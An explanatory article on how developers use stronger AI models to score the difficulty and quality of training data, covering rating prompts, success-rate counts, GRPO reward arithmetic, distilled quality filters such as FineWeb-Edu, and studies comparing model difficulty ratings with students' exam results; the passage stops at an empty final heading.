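# Using stronger models to label the difficulty and quality of training data

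## What does it mean for a stronger model to label training data?

When preparing data to train an AI model, developers can label each example with a score for its difficulty or for its quality, meaning how correct, clear and useful it is. They use the scores to decide which examples the model trains on, how often and in what order. People can do the scoring, but training sets often hold more examples than people could read, so developers increasingly use an advanced AI model, the grader, instead. The student, the model that trains on the labelled examples, is usually smaller and weaker.

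Suppose a developer wants a small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to get better at geometry. One question in the training set has a diagram of a circle with centre O and points A, B and C on its edge. The task is to find the angle AOC. The only number given, 35°, appears in the diagram, next to B. The answer key gives 70°, because an angle at the centre is twice the angle at the edge that stands on the same arc. The developer gives the question, diagram and answer to a much larger multimodal model, which also handles images and text, and asks it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The larger model rates it 2.

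That 2 is a label, and the developer may use it to discard the question as too easy, train the student on it more often than on other questions, or place it near the start of training. The student has not attempted the question yet, and the grader may have no information about what this particular student can do.

### Two ways to train on the same question

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to imitate worked solutions. The developer pairs each question with a solution, and training adjusts the student's weights to make each successive token (word fragment) of that solution more probable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on training language models, calls this stage cheap and stable because the student learns something from every word of the solution. In one run it describes, the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313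 steps.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs only the answer key. The student writes several complete attempts at each question, and a program compares each final answer with the key and assigns a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

Checking the answers is harder than it sounds. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on two multimodal models, describes students that must put the final answer between special markers so that a program can find it, because asking a language model to pick out the answer often failed. "43" and "43.0" count as the same answer to a mathematics question, but not when the task is to read text off an image. The team also turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones, because a lucky guess earns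 the same reward as a solution.

Developers commonly train a student by imitation before using reinforcement, because reinforcement can only strengthen attempts that the student already makes. Verma's first reinforcement run earned zero reward for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task. The handbook recommends a short round of fine-tuning to fix this problem.

### What the labels decide

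The crudest way to use a label is to drop examples. In *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered Geometry3K, a collection of geometry questions with diagrams much like the one above, and a second set of school questions. They had the untrained student attempt each question many times and computed its success rate, the share of attempts that were correct. About half of the questions were ones the student almost always or almost never solved. They kept 2,074 questions with success rates between 0.1 and 0.87 for a first stage of training, and 614 harder ones, between 0.084 and 0.25, for a second.

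A gentler approach is to weight the data. The GLM team sorts questions into tiers from very easy to very hard and draws more often from the middle tiers as training goes on. *DecoupleMix* (Xie, Guo et al., 2026) weights whole datasets instead of single questions. A grader scores 150 examples from each dataset, and datasets with higher scores tend to get a larger share of the training budget. A counterweight keeps a few datasets from taking the whole budget.

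Difficulty labels can also determine the order in which a model sees training data, or how that data is sampled. Such a scheme is called a curriculum, and it often runs from easy to hard. *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (Deng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into four stages, mainly by how often GPT gets them right in ten attempts. *P1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for physics olympiad problems, starts with questions whose success rate is below 0.7 and later lowers that limit.

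These uses extend beyond reinforcement learning. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a difficulty estimator for supervised fine-tuning, on the grounds that very easy queries add little to skills the model already has and very hard ones give it too little to learn from. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but in reinforcement learning some arithmetic supports the corresponding claim.

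### Why eight right answers teach nothing

A reward of 1 means little without something to compare it with. Many current recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each of the student's attempts with its other attempts at the same question. In the simplest form, an attempt's credit is its reward minus the average reward of the group.

Say the student attempts the circle question eight times and gets it right twice. The group average is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training pushes the student towards the two correct attempts and, more weakly, away from each of the six wrong ones. If all eight attempts are right, the average is 1 and every credit is 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight are wrong, the average is 0 and so is every credit. In both cases the student learns nothing from the eight solutions, even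 though generating them is the slow and expensive part of the process.

How often this happens depends on the student's success rate, *p*. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the chance that a group of *G* attempts is unanimous as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, the chance of all right plus the chance of all wrong. A second quantity is the variance of the reward, which measures how far rewards typically spread around their average. Since the reward is always 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so the average squared reward is also *p*, and the variance is *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). For groups of eight:

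| Success rate | Chance that all eight attempts agree | Reward variance, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 5.8% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 0.09 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 0.01 |

The variance matters because it sets the typical size of the credits. *Learning at the Right Pace* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that the average squared credit in a group of *G* attempts is (1 − 1/*G*) × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. With eight attempts, this is about 0.22 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.08 at 0.1. Both the variance and the chance of a mixed group are highest at a success rate of 0.5, which is why many recipes look for questions that the student gets right about half the time.

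More attempts help with hard questions. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the success rate *p* is small, the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures is roughly *G* times *p*. At a success rate of 0.01, going from eight attempts to sixteen raises that chance from about 8% to about 15% but doubles the compute.

The original GRPO also divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (the square root of the variance). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, and drops the division. With the division, the average update scales with √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of one half and 0.3 at 0.1. Questions with a success rate near one half still produce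 the largest updates, but by a smaller margin than without the division. Under either version, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

A more basic qualification, which Mahrooghi and colleagues stress, is that *p*(1 − *p*) does not determine the size of the update by itself. The rest of the formula depends on how the right attempts differ from the wrong ones, which varies with the question and the model. A yes-or-no question that the student answers by guessing has a success rate of 0.5 and the largest possible variance, but the student can learn very little from it. It seems safest to treat *p*(1 − *p*) as a rough ceiling on what a question can teach at a given moment. Questions with a success rate near 0 or 1 are very probably not worth training on, but a rate near 0.5 doesn't guarantee that a question is good.

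### Hard for whom?

The value of *p* depends on both the question and the solver. The example is trivial for someone who remembers the circle theorem, and presumably for a large multimodal model. A small student model that misreads the tiny 35 as an 85 will fail it every time, even if its geometric reasoning is correct. Difficulty for people, for the grader and for this student are separate quantities, and the formula above uses only the student's own success rate.

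Published pipelines do not always distinguish a question's difficulty for the labeling model from its difficulty for the model being trained. Deng and colleagues measure difficulty by GPT's performance and then train Qwen-2.5-VL, so a question that GPT gets right ten times out of ten with a short solution goes into the first stage, regardless of how Qwen would have scored on it. The GLM team combines the success rates of several models with difficulty labels from human experts. The combined label is not the success rate of any one solver, though it may well be useful for sorting.

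How difficult a question is for the student also changes during training. In a pilot by the GLM team, the model answered over half of the training questions with more than 90% accuracy after only 200 steps. A difficulty label that was right at the start of training can soon be badly out of date, so the team keeps re-estimating difficulty as the model trains.

### Hard, or just wrong?

A question's quality is separate from its difficulty. Quality depends on whether the answer key is right, whether the text matches the image, whether the question contains enough information to answer it, and whether there is anything worth learning from it. The P1-VL pipeline measures the two separately. It estimates difficulty from 72 attempts per question by a mid-sized model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and uses a stronger model to check that the image and question belong together and that no physical factor or numerical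 value is missing.

In practice, measures of quality and difficulty overlap. Xie and colleagues have their grader score quality (accuracy, hallucination, relevance and grammar) separately from difficulty, but one of the six components of their difficulty score is how ambiguous the task is. Ambiguity has a small weight, but it raises the difficulty score of questions that are often just badly written.

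The same problem is worse for success rates. Suppose the answer key to the circle question wrongly gives 35° instead of 70°. A student that solves it correctly eight times scores zero each time, so the question looks impossible. If one attempt instead copies the 35 from the diagram, it is the only one rewarded, and training pushes the student towards the mistake.

Examples that look hard are often mislabelled. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection that people have since relabelled. All 66 got the same 1,892 photographs wrong. Among those for which the relabelling gave a clear answer, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a search for hard images is meant to find.

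*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in programming, where hidden tests serve as the answer key. A model attempted each task eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to a task description, to state a requirement it had left out, raised the same model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. Neither study used diagram questions, so the percentages will not carry over to geometry, but a faulty key should still lower the success rate there, because that rate depends on the key as much as on the solver.

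### Where the labels come from

A developer can label the circle question in four main ways. In direct rating, the grader reads the question and scores it without the student attempting it, as in the 2 out of 5 above. To measure a success rate, a model, ideally the student, attempts the question repeatedly while a program counts the successes. A rule-based label uses only visible features, such as the length of the question, the number of steps in the solution or the format of the answer, and needs no model's judgement. In self-grading, the grader is the student itself, an earlier version of it or a closely related model. The methods need very different amounts of compute. A direct rating takes one reading by a large model, a success rate may take dozens of full attempts by a small one, and a rule takes almost no compute.

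Using a model to label training data raises three concerns. The first is accuracy, because the grader's scores may not match how hard or good the examples are for the student or anyone else. The second is circularity, because a grader too similar to the student may give high scores to the mistakes that training was supposed to remove. The third is inherited bias, where the grader's systematic errors or preferences may pass to the student through the scores or the choice of examples.

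## How does a stronger model produce a difficulty or quality label?

The circle question's score of 2 out of 5 came from a prompt, a scale and a few lines of code that turned the grader's reply into a number. A grader can also attempt the questions itself, or score a sample of the data to train a small model to score the rest. Each procedure can introduce errors that you can't see in the final number.

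### Asking for a rating

In direct rating, the developer sends the grader every example with the same instructions. A short prompt for image questions might read:

> Look at the image, then read the question and the reference answer. Rate how hard it is to reach the answer, from 1 to 5. Ignore how well the question is written.
>
> 1: Read one obvious fact off the image. Example: what colour is the car?
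>
> 2: Apply one familiar rule. Example: two angles of a triangle are marked; find the third.
>
> 3: Combine two or three familiar rules.
>
> 4: Work through several steps, where finding the method is part of the problem.
>
> 5: Build a long argument or use specialist knowledge.
>
> Reply only in this form: {"reason": "one sentence", "difficulty": a whole number}

The descriptions and examples anchor the scale. Without them, the grader has no fixed definition of a 3 and may apply the score differently from one question to the next. Instead of writing their own scale, some developers use an existing one, such as the scale GPT-4o has used to rate competition mathematics problems.

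For the circle question, the grader might explain that the solver only has to double the marked angle, and then write 2. A program stores the number from the "difficulty" field. If the grader replies "between 2 and 3", the program has no single whole number to store, so the developer has to ask again or drop the example. Dropping examples can skew the data if the grader gives unusable replies more often on long or unusual questions.

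The order of the fields also matters. A language model writes from left to right, so its reason can influence the score only if the reason comes first. Xie and colleagues ask for the scores first. In one of their published examples, the grader gives a task 5 out of 5 for ambiguity, then explains that the task is straightforward, with no uncertainty, which should be a 1 on their scale. The human rating was also 5, perhaps because the answer text was garbled, but the grader's stated reason does not support its score.

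Anchors can also suggest more precision than the grader has. Xie and colleagues tie the accuracy score to the share of the answer that is wrong: 5 for none, 4 for up to 10%, down to 1 for 40% or more. One answer described electronic access panels on both sides of a gate when the photograph showed only one. The grader put the error at 4% of the answer and gave it a score of 4. The score is reasonable, but there is no clear way to measure the 4%.

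### Why the scores bunch together

*OmniThoughtVis* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used direct rating on millions of image questions. A large model, Qwen-VL-Max, wrote a worked solution to each question. A faster model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-Flash, then read the image, question and solution and returned a difficulty score, a quality score and topic tags. The team chose the faster model because scoring speed was a bottleneck, so the grader is not necessarily the strongest model available. The grader also saw a finished solution, which may make a question look easier than it is for a student who doesn't have one.

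The final collection holds 1.8 million examples, with these scores:

| Score | Share of examples by difficulty | Share of examples by quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.1% for scores 1 to 3 together |
| 2 | 23.6% | |
| 3 | 46.5% | |
| 4 | 29.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 91.5% |

The five-point difficulty scale is in effect a three-point scale, and the quality scale barely separates the examples. Two randomly chosen examples have different difficulty scores about 64% of the time, but different quality scores only about 16% of the time. Developers can't use the quality scores to find the best tenth of the data, because more than nine-tenths of it has the top score. The difficulty scores allow only coarse cuts, since a threshold of 3 keeps 76% of the examples and a threshold of 4 keeps 30%. Yue and colleagues select examples with a difficulty of 4 or more and use quality mainly for inspection.

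Several things could explain why the scores bunch together. The examples may really be alike, since a strong model wrote all the solutions and most are probably good. The descriptions of the lowest and highest levels may fit few examples in the data. Level 1 here means naming a plain colour or shape, which few reasoning datasets ask for. The grader also sees each example without others to compare it to, so middling difficulty and high quality are safe scores to give.

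A developer can't tell from the distribution alone which of these is the cause. *Better Reasoning with Less Data* (2025) also reports image-text quality scores skewed heavily towards the top and treats the skew as a sign that the ranking works, but a lenient grader would produce the same skew.

### Counting a strong model's successes

The developer can avoid asking for an opinion by counting how often the grader solves each question. Deng and colleagues define their four stages, based on ten attempts by GPT, as follows:

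| Stage | Correct answers out of ten | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 or more |
| 3 | 2 to 9 | any number |
| 4 | 0 or 1 | any number |

Solution length alone separates the first two stages; GPT's successes play no part in the split. Length is close to a rule-based label, and it varies with how finely the solver divides its work.

They needed a second measure because a very strong solver gets nearly everything right. A simple formula from educational testing shows the problem. Give every solver an ability and every question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and let the chance of success be 1/(1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability)). When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Now take a student with ability 0 and a strong solver with ability 5:

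| Difficulty of question | Student's success rate | Strong solver's success rate | Chance that the strong solver gets ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | 99.3% | 94% |
| 2 | 12% | 95.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 50% | 0.1% |

For the student, the question at −2 is easy and the one at 0 is about ideal for reinforcement learning. The strong solver will almost certainly get ten out of ten on both. It fails roughly 1 in 1,100 attempts at the first and 1 in 150 at the second, so telling them apart reliably would take about a thousand attempts at each. The strong solver's count is most informative for questions with a difficulty around 5, which the student almost never solves and so can learn little from.

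Chance also affects which stage a question is placed in. Under Deng and colleagues' rules, the same question at difficulty 2 would land in stage 1 or 2 about 62% of the time and in stage 3 otherwise.

Using several solvers of different strengths spreads the questions out better. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-AutoThink*, ran three models eight times each on every question. The weakest was Qwen-Omni-7B. Above it came a specialist for the type of input, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B for images, and above that a model trained to reason at length, such as Seed-VL 1.5. The levels depend on how many of the eight runs each model got right:

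| Level | Weakest model | Specialist | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 or 8 | | |
| 2 | 4 to 6 | 7 or 8 | |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 8 | |
| 4 | | 0 to 2 | 7 or 8 |
| 5 | | | 0 to 2 |

The weakest model's results distinguish among the easy questions, and the strongest model's results distinguish among the hard ones. The method takes 24 attempts per question. Yang and colleagues used the difficulty levels to build a test and to decide which training examples should include written reasoning (levels 3 to 5) and which should give only the answer.

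The published cut-offs can leave a question without a level. This happens if the weakest model gets exactly three runs right and the other two models get all eight. It also happens if the weakest model gets none right, the specialist gets five and the reasoning model gets eight.

A bigger problem is that the levels may not rank difficulty correctly for other models. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy falls steadily as the level rises. On image questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy falls from 85% at level 1 through 65%, 58% and 37% to 25% at level 5. But this appears to be the same model that defined the lower levels, so some of the fall follows from how the levels were defined. The newer Qwen3-Omni scores 86%, 64%, 52%, 57% and 54% on the same levels, so level 5 is no harder for it than level 3.

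### Teaching a small model to score

Having a large model attempt or even read every example soon becomes too expensive, especially for the web text and captions used in pretraining. The usual solution is distillation, where the large model scores a sample and a small model learns to predict those scores, then labels the full dataset.

FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text that Hugging Face released in 2024, made the method popular. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored about 450,000 web documents from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small scorer trained on those labels then rated the rest of FineWeb, the much larger collection the sample came from. FineWeb-Edu keeps documents that score at least 3. MLM-Filter, also from 2024, applied the same approach to image-caption pairs, using GPT-4V as the grader.

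The method is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a remake of FineWeb-Edu that keeps the original prompt and the same 450,000 documents but replaces Llama with an openly licensed grader. The resulting scorer rated all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb, so the grader read about one document in 54,000. Grading only a sample saves money. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that trains models only on text suitable for primary schools, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with even a relatively cheap model, Gemini Flash, would cost about $46 million.

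Later papers extend these methods to image data. In *Trust the Model* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash scores image-caption pairs from 1 to 10 and explains each score, people review the labels, and a small vision-language model learns to produce both. The sample included 2,500 pairs from a collection of 12 million. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) extends quality scoring to web pages that mix several images with long passages of text. CLIPScore, the older standard filter, can't handle such pages because it measures how well one caption matches one image. The new scorer learns from real images paired with text generated to a chosen level of quality, and that level serves as the label.

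Errors can enter at every step, starting with the definition of what the label should measure. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found in preliminary tests that asking a model to rate a document's overall quality produced inconsistent labels, because "text quality" can mean many things. It then chose narrower criteria, such as educational value.

The choice of grader also affects the labels. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which describes a German version of the same pipeline, compared three models and found that they produced different distributions of scores, so a threshold of 3 means something different under each grader. Developers can test candidate graders against a reference set, but the reference set has errors too. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) chose its grader and prompt using 100 texts. People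 had scored 50 of them. The other 50 were translations from FineWeb-Edu that kept the scores from its small scorer, so half of the reference scores came from an earlier distilled model.

The grader may also receive only part of the document. The German pipeline cut documents off at 4,096 tokens, so nothing after that point could affect the score.

The small scorer then has to imitate the grader, which can work well. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) distilled a 32-billion-parameter labeller into one with half a billion parameters, which labels 50 times faster. Average agreement with other annotators fell only from 0.74 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an average can hide large errors on rare kinds of document. Small scorers also tend to pull scores towards the middle. If a scorer can't distinguish a 5 from a 3, its safest prediction is about 4 for both.

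The last step is to choose a cut-off score. According to figures in *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which adapts the FineWeb-Edu scale to medical text, about 8% of general web text scores 3 or more on the original scale and 36% scores 2 or more. Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 therefore more than quadruples the amount of data that passes. Rounding also matters, because a small scorer usually outputs fractions, and a 2.6 can become a 2 or a 3 depending on the rule. The medical project tested several rounding rules for this reason.

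When good documents are rare, a scorer with a low error rate can still accept many bad ones. Suppose that 8% of documents are good, and that the scorer accepts 90% of those and 3% of the others. Out of 1,000 documents, it accepts 72 of the 80 good ones and about 28 of the 920 bad ones, so more than a quarter of the accepted documents are bad. A stricter filter accepts fewer bad documents but also rejects more good ones. The filter in *LittleLearner* lets through almost no text above primary-school level on two test collections, but it keeps only 35–42% of the suitable documents.

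### Hard to see or hard to work out?

A student can fail an image question even when its reasoning is sound, as the misread 35 showed. The circle question could have two versions. In the first, the 35° label is tiny and faint, but the solution needs only one theorem. In the second, the label is large and clear, but the solution takes four steps. A student that fails the first version needs practice at reading diagrams, or a sharper image, while one that fails the second needs practice at geometry.

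A single score cannot distinguish the two. The level 4 anchor used by Yue and colleagues covers multi-step reasoning, subtle visual cues and rare concepts, so either version could get a 4. Existing tests have the same problem. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) points out that most of them measure perception together with reasoning and specialist knowledge, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed.

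Xie and colleagues do score the two separately, but then merge them. Their difficulty score is a weighted average of six ratings from 1 to 5:

*D* = (0.5 × text complexity + 0.5 × image complexity + 2 × linking image and text + 1.5 × prior knowledge + 1 × faintness of visual cues + 0.3 × ambiguity) / 5.8

Suppose both circle questions get 2 for text, 2 for image, 3 for prior knowledge and 1 for ambiguity, which contributes 6.8 to the sum. The version with the faint label gets 5 for visual cues and 2 for linking image and text, adding 5 + 4 = 9. The version with the longer solution gets 1 and 4, adding 1 + 8 = 9. Both get a final score of 15.8/5.8, or about 2.7, which hides the difference the grader recorded in the separate scores.

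Other labels can miss how hard an image is to read. Deng and colleagues' step count would put the faint-label question in stage 1 if GPT can read the label, because the solution is so short. Their training method concentrates on important reasoning steps. It did slightly worse than a rival model, Vision-R1, on the MathVerse test (42.1% against 42.9%) but better on the other tests they report. They attribute the MathVerse result to questions that depend on detailed perception. In *Better Reasoning with Less Data*, the grader judges the text partly against captions of the image, so a faint label missing from the captions can't affect that part of the score.

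The simplest fix is to ask for two scores and keep both. In the sample prompt, the developer would replace "difficulty" with "seeing" and "reasoning" and write anchors for each. The grader still has to estimate what a weaker model can see, and if it easily reads a small label in the diagram, it may not account for the label's size. The developer can check the scores against the student's attempts. If the student fails with the diagram alone but succeeds when every label is also typed out, the difficulty was probably in seeing.

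### Grading the solution against a checklist

A grader can also look for the weak point in the student's own work. *RuCL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for a good solution. It grades how difficult the criteria are for a particular student, while the other methods grade the questions.

First, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 20 candidate criteria. The untrained student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then answered 2,000 training questions, and a grader recorded which criteria applied to each answer and which of those the answer met. The team kept six criteria that applied to at least 99% of the answers:

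| Criterion | Share of applicable answers that met it |
|---|---|
| Looks at the part of the image the question is about | 99.4% |
| Mentions only things that are in the image | 98.3% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning | 91.7% |
| Answers the question asked | 86.1% |
| Each step follows from the last | 69.4% |
| Backs its inferences with visual evidence | 68.6% |

Only 47.9% of the final answers were correct. The results suggest that the student interprets images well but reasons poorly, though they may overstate its visual skill for two reasons. The grader is also a multimodal model, so it can catch a misread label only if it reads the label correctly. The 99% rule also removed the criteria that test particular visual skills. For example, the criterion for counting objects correctly applied to only 22.9% of the answers, and the student failed it about one time in eight.

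During reinforcement learning, the final answer makes up 70% of the reward and the rubric score 30%. At first, the rubric score uses only the four criteria that the student met most often. Once the student's average on those has been at least 0.9 for 20 training steps in a row, the weight gradually shifts to the other two criteria.

In one published example, the student has to find the length of a triangle's side. It gives the right answer, 20, but it confuses two heights and its argument doesn't lead to 20. This attempt would earn full marks if the reward depended only on the answer. The grader passes it on three of the four easy criteria and neither of the hard ones, so it would earn 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925 early in training but only 0.7 after the shift to the hard criteria.

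Averaged over seven tests, the student scored 57.1% when trained on final answers alone and 57.6% with all six criteria weighted equally throughout. Shifting the weight from easy to hard criteria in a straight line gave 58.4%, and an S-shaped shift gave 60.1%. The evidence for ranking criteria by difficulty is therefore the 0.8-point gain from equal weights to the straight-line shift. Changing the shape of the shift added another 1.7 points, about twice as much.

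## How well do a model's difficulty ratings match what people find hard?

When a prompt asks how hard a question is without saying for whom, the natural reading is how hard it is for people. Ratings of that kind can be checked against student results, because examination boards try new questions on hundreds of students and record how many get each one right. Several research teams have asked models to rate such questions and compared the ratings with the students' results.

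### Comparing two orders

Most of them measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the scores. Here a grader has rated five exam questions from 0 to 100:

| Question | Students who fail it | Rank for students | Grader's rating | Rank for grader | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
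| B | 25% | 2 | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 40% | 3 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 60% | 4 | 45 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 85% | 5 | 30 | 3 | 4 |

For *n* questions without ties, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 14, so *ρ* = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0 on average. With a correlation of 0.3, this grader puts six of the ten possible pairs in the right order, only about one more than tossing a coin would. In a large set where both kinds of score follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 means about 59% of pairs are in the right order, 0.44 means 65%, and 0.88 means 85%.

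The grader also rated no question above 45, although 85% of the students failed question E. The correlation doesn't reflect how low the ratings are, but a developer who kept only questions rated 50 or more would have none left.

### Four exams and 21 graders

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison. It covers 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students, and 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. It also covers 1,338 reading and writing questions and 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, the US college admission test. The SAT questions are labelled only as easy, medium or hard. Each grader saw the question with its correct answer, so it could judge the difficulty without solving the question first.

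| Grader | Average | SAT maths | SAT reading and writing | Cambridge reading | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| All 21 graders | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

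More capable models rank question difficulty better, but only up to a point. The oldest small models do hardly better than chance, and mid-level models reach about 0.35. Above that level, answering more questions correctly doesn't reliably improve the ranking. GPT-5 answered about 95% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 about 91%, but GPT-4.1 ranked their difficulty better on three of the four exams. On SAT maths, even the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than GPT-5 (0.40 against 0.25).

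Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that human experts' ratings also match measured difficulty only weakly. This weak match is one reason exam boards still pay for trials with students.

### Are newer graders better?

Developers have since replaced most of these models. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tested several current models on 201 of the same medical questions and on 158 questions from the US exam for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.44 on the medical questions and 0.49 on the physician assistant questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.39 and 0.42. In the earlier test, GPT-5 had reached 0.36 on the full medical set.

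The best current graders may be somewhat better on medicine, where the older ones were weakest, but they still order only about two in three pairs of questions correctly. Even that improvement is uncertain, because with 201 questions, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.55, and GPT-5's result falls well within it. There seem to be no published figures for these newer models on the other three exams.

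### Leaning towards easy

Li and colleagues found that the stronger graders' ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale, while the measured difficulties varied widely. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), a study of a large reading and writing test, also reports that as models became more capable, they rated most questions as easy.

Xiong and colleagues asked models to rate each question's difficulty as a percentile, the share of exam questions that are easier, so an accurate grader's ratings should average about 50. On the medical licensing exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings averaged 19 and never went above 68, and Claude Opus 5's averaged 25.

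This bunching can't fully explain the poor match, though Li and colleagues call it the root cause. Rank correlation depends on the order of the scores, not their spread, so a grader could give only ratings between 10 and 30 and still get a perfect 1, as long as the order was right and there were no ties. Conversely, Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, had an average rating of 53, almost exactly where it should be, but a correlation of only 0.16.

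In the same medical study, Xiong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 another 466 licensing questions with their measured difficulty and had it describe what the questions at each of five levels have in common. With this guide in their prompt, the graders gave the test questions a wider spread of ratings, and GPT-5.6 Sol's highest rating rose from 68 to 88. Claude Opus 5's agreement with the true five levels rose from 0.20 to 0.33, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all five commercial models ranked the questions slightly or clearly worse than before on both exams. Written anchors, like those in the sample prompt for the circle question, can evidently make a cut-off more sensible without improving the ranking.

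One question from the physician assistants' exam suggests why it is hard to rank questions by how difficult people find them. A woman who wants a copper contraceptive coil has a history of a blood clot, an ectopic pregnancy, chlamydia, endometriosis and Wilson disease. Examinees must identify which of these rules out the coil. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder in which copper builds up in the body. Finding it requires one rarely taught fact and almost no reasoning, but many people don't know the fact, and the other conditions look more alarming. A grader that has already learned the fact and has also seen the answer has little evidence that the question is hard.

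### Do the models' own mistakes match people's?

If models' difficulty ratings are unreliable, their performance on the questions may be a better guide. Li and colleagues had their 21 models sit the exams without seeing the answers, then calculated each question's difficulty from which models got it right. They used the ability-and-difficulty formula introduced earlier to explain why a strong solver can't tell easy questions apart.

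The resulting difficulties correlated with the human ones at 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT maths, with the other two exams in between. The average over the four exams is 0.28, the same as for the average grader's ratings. Li and colleagues describe these results as worse than the models' ratings, which is true if the comparison is with a good grader such as GPT-4.1.

The main problem is that the models make too few mistakes. On the medical exam, 76% of the questions were solved by more than 90% of the models, as were 70% of the questions in the third that people found hardest. The models' results therefore give almost no information about the relative difficulty of most questions on that exam. On SAT maths, 32% of the questions in the hardest third were solved by nearly all models. There were almost no questions that people found easy and most models failed.

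*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared the words that models and people missed in 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make words from seven given letters. Each puzzle had results from 10,000 players. The correlation between models' misses and people's misses ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. About 91% of players found "data", but 94% of the model set-ups missed it, and the gap for "papa" was nearly as large. Both words must have appeared many times in the models' training data, so vocabulary can't be the reason. Tuck and Verma suspect that unusual letter patterns make models unlikely to generate these words, but they did not test this.

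### When graders agree with each other

In Li and colleagues' test, the stronger models' ratings matched each other more closely than they matched what the students found hard. Random errors would differ from model to model, so the ratings seem to reflect a common measure of difficulty that partly differs from the students'. Tuck and Verma found a similar overlap, with an average correlation of 0.46 between models' results on which puzzles were hard. They caution that this figure compares whole puzzles, which smooths out noise, while their comparison with people uses single words.

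This means that agreement between two graders is weak evidence that either is right about what people find hard. It also limits how much averaging several graders can help. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings of several models, starting with the best and adding the next best each time. On SAT maths, the correlation rose from 0.56 with one model to 0.66 with fourteen, then fell as weaker models were added. On the medical exam, adding models lowered the correlation from the start. Choosing models this way also requires human results to know which graders are best.

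### Two ways to get better ratings

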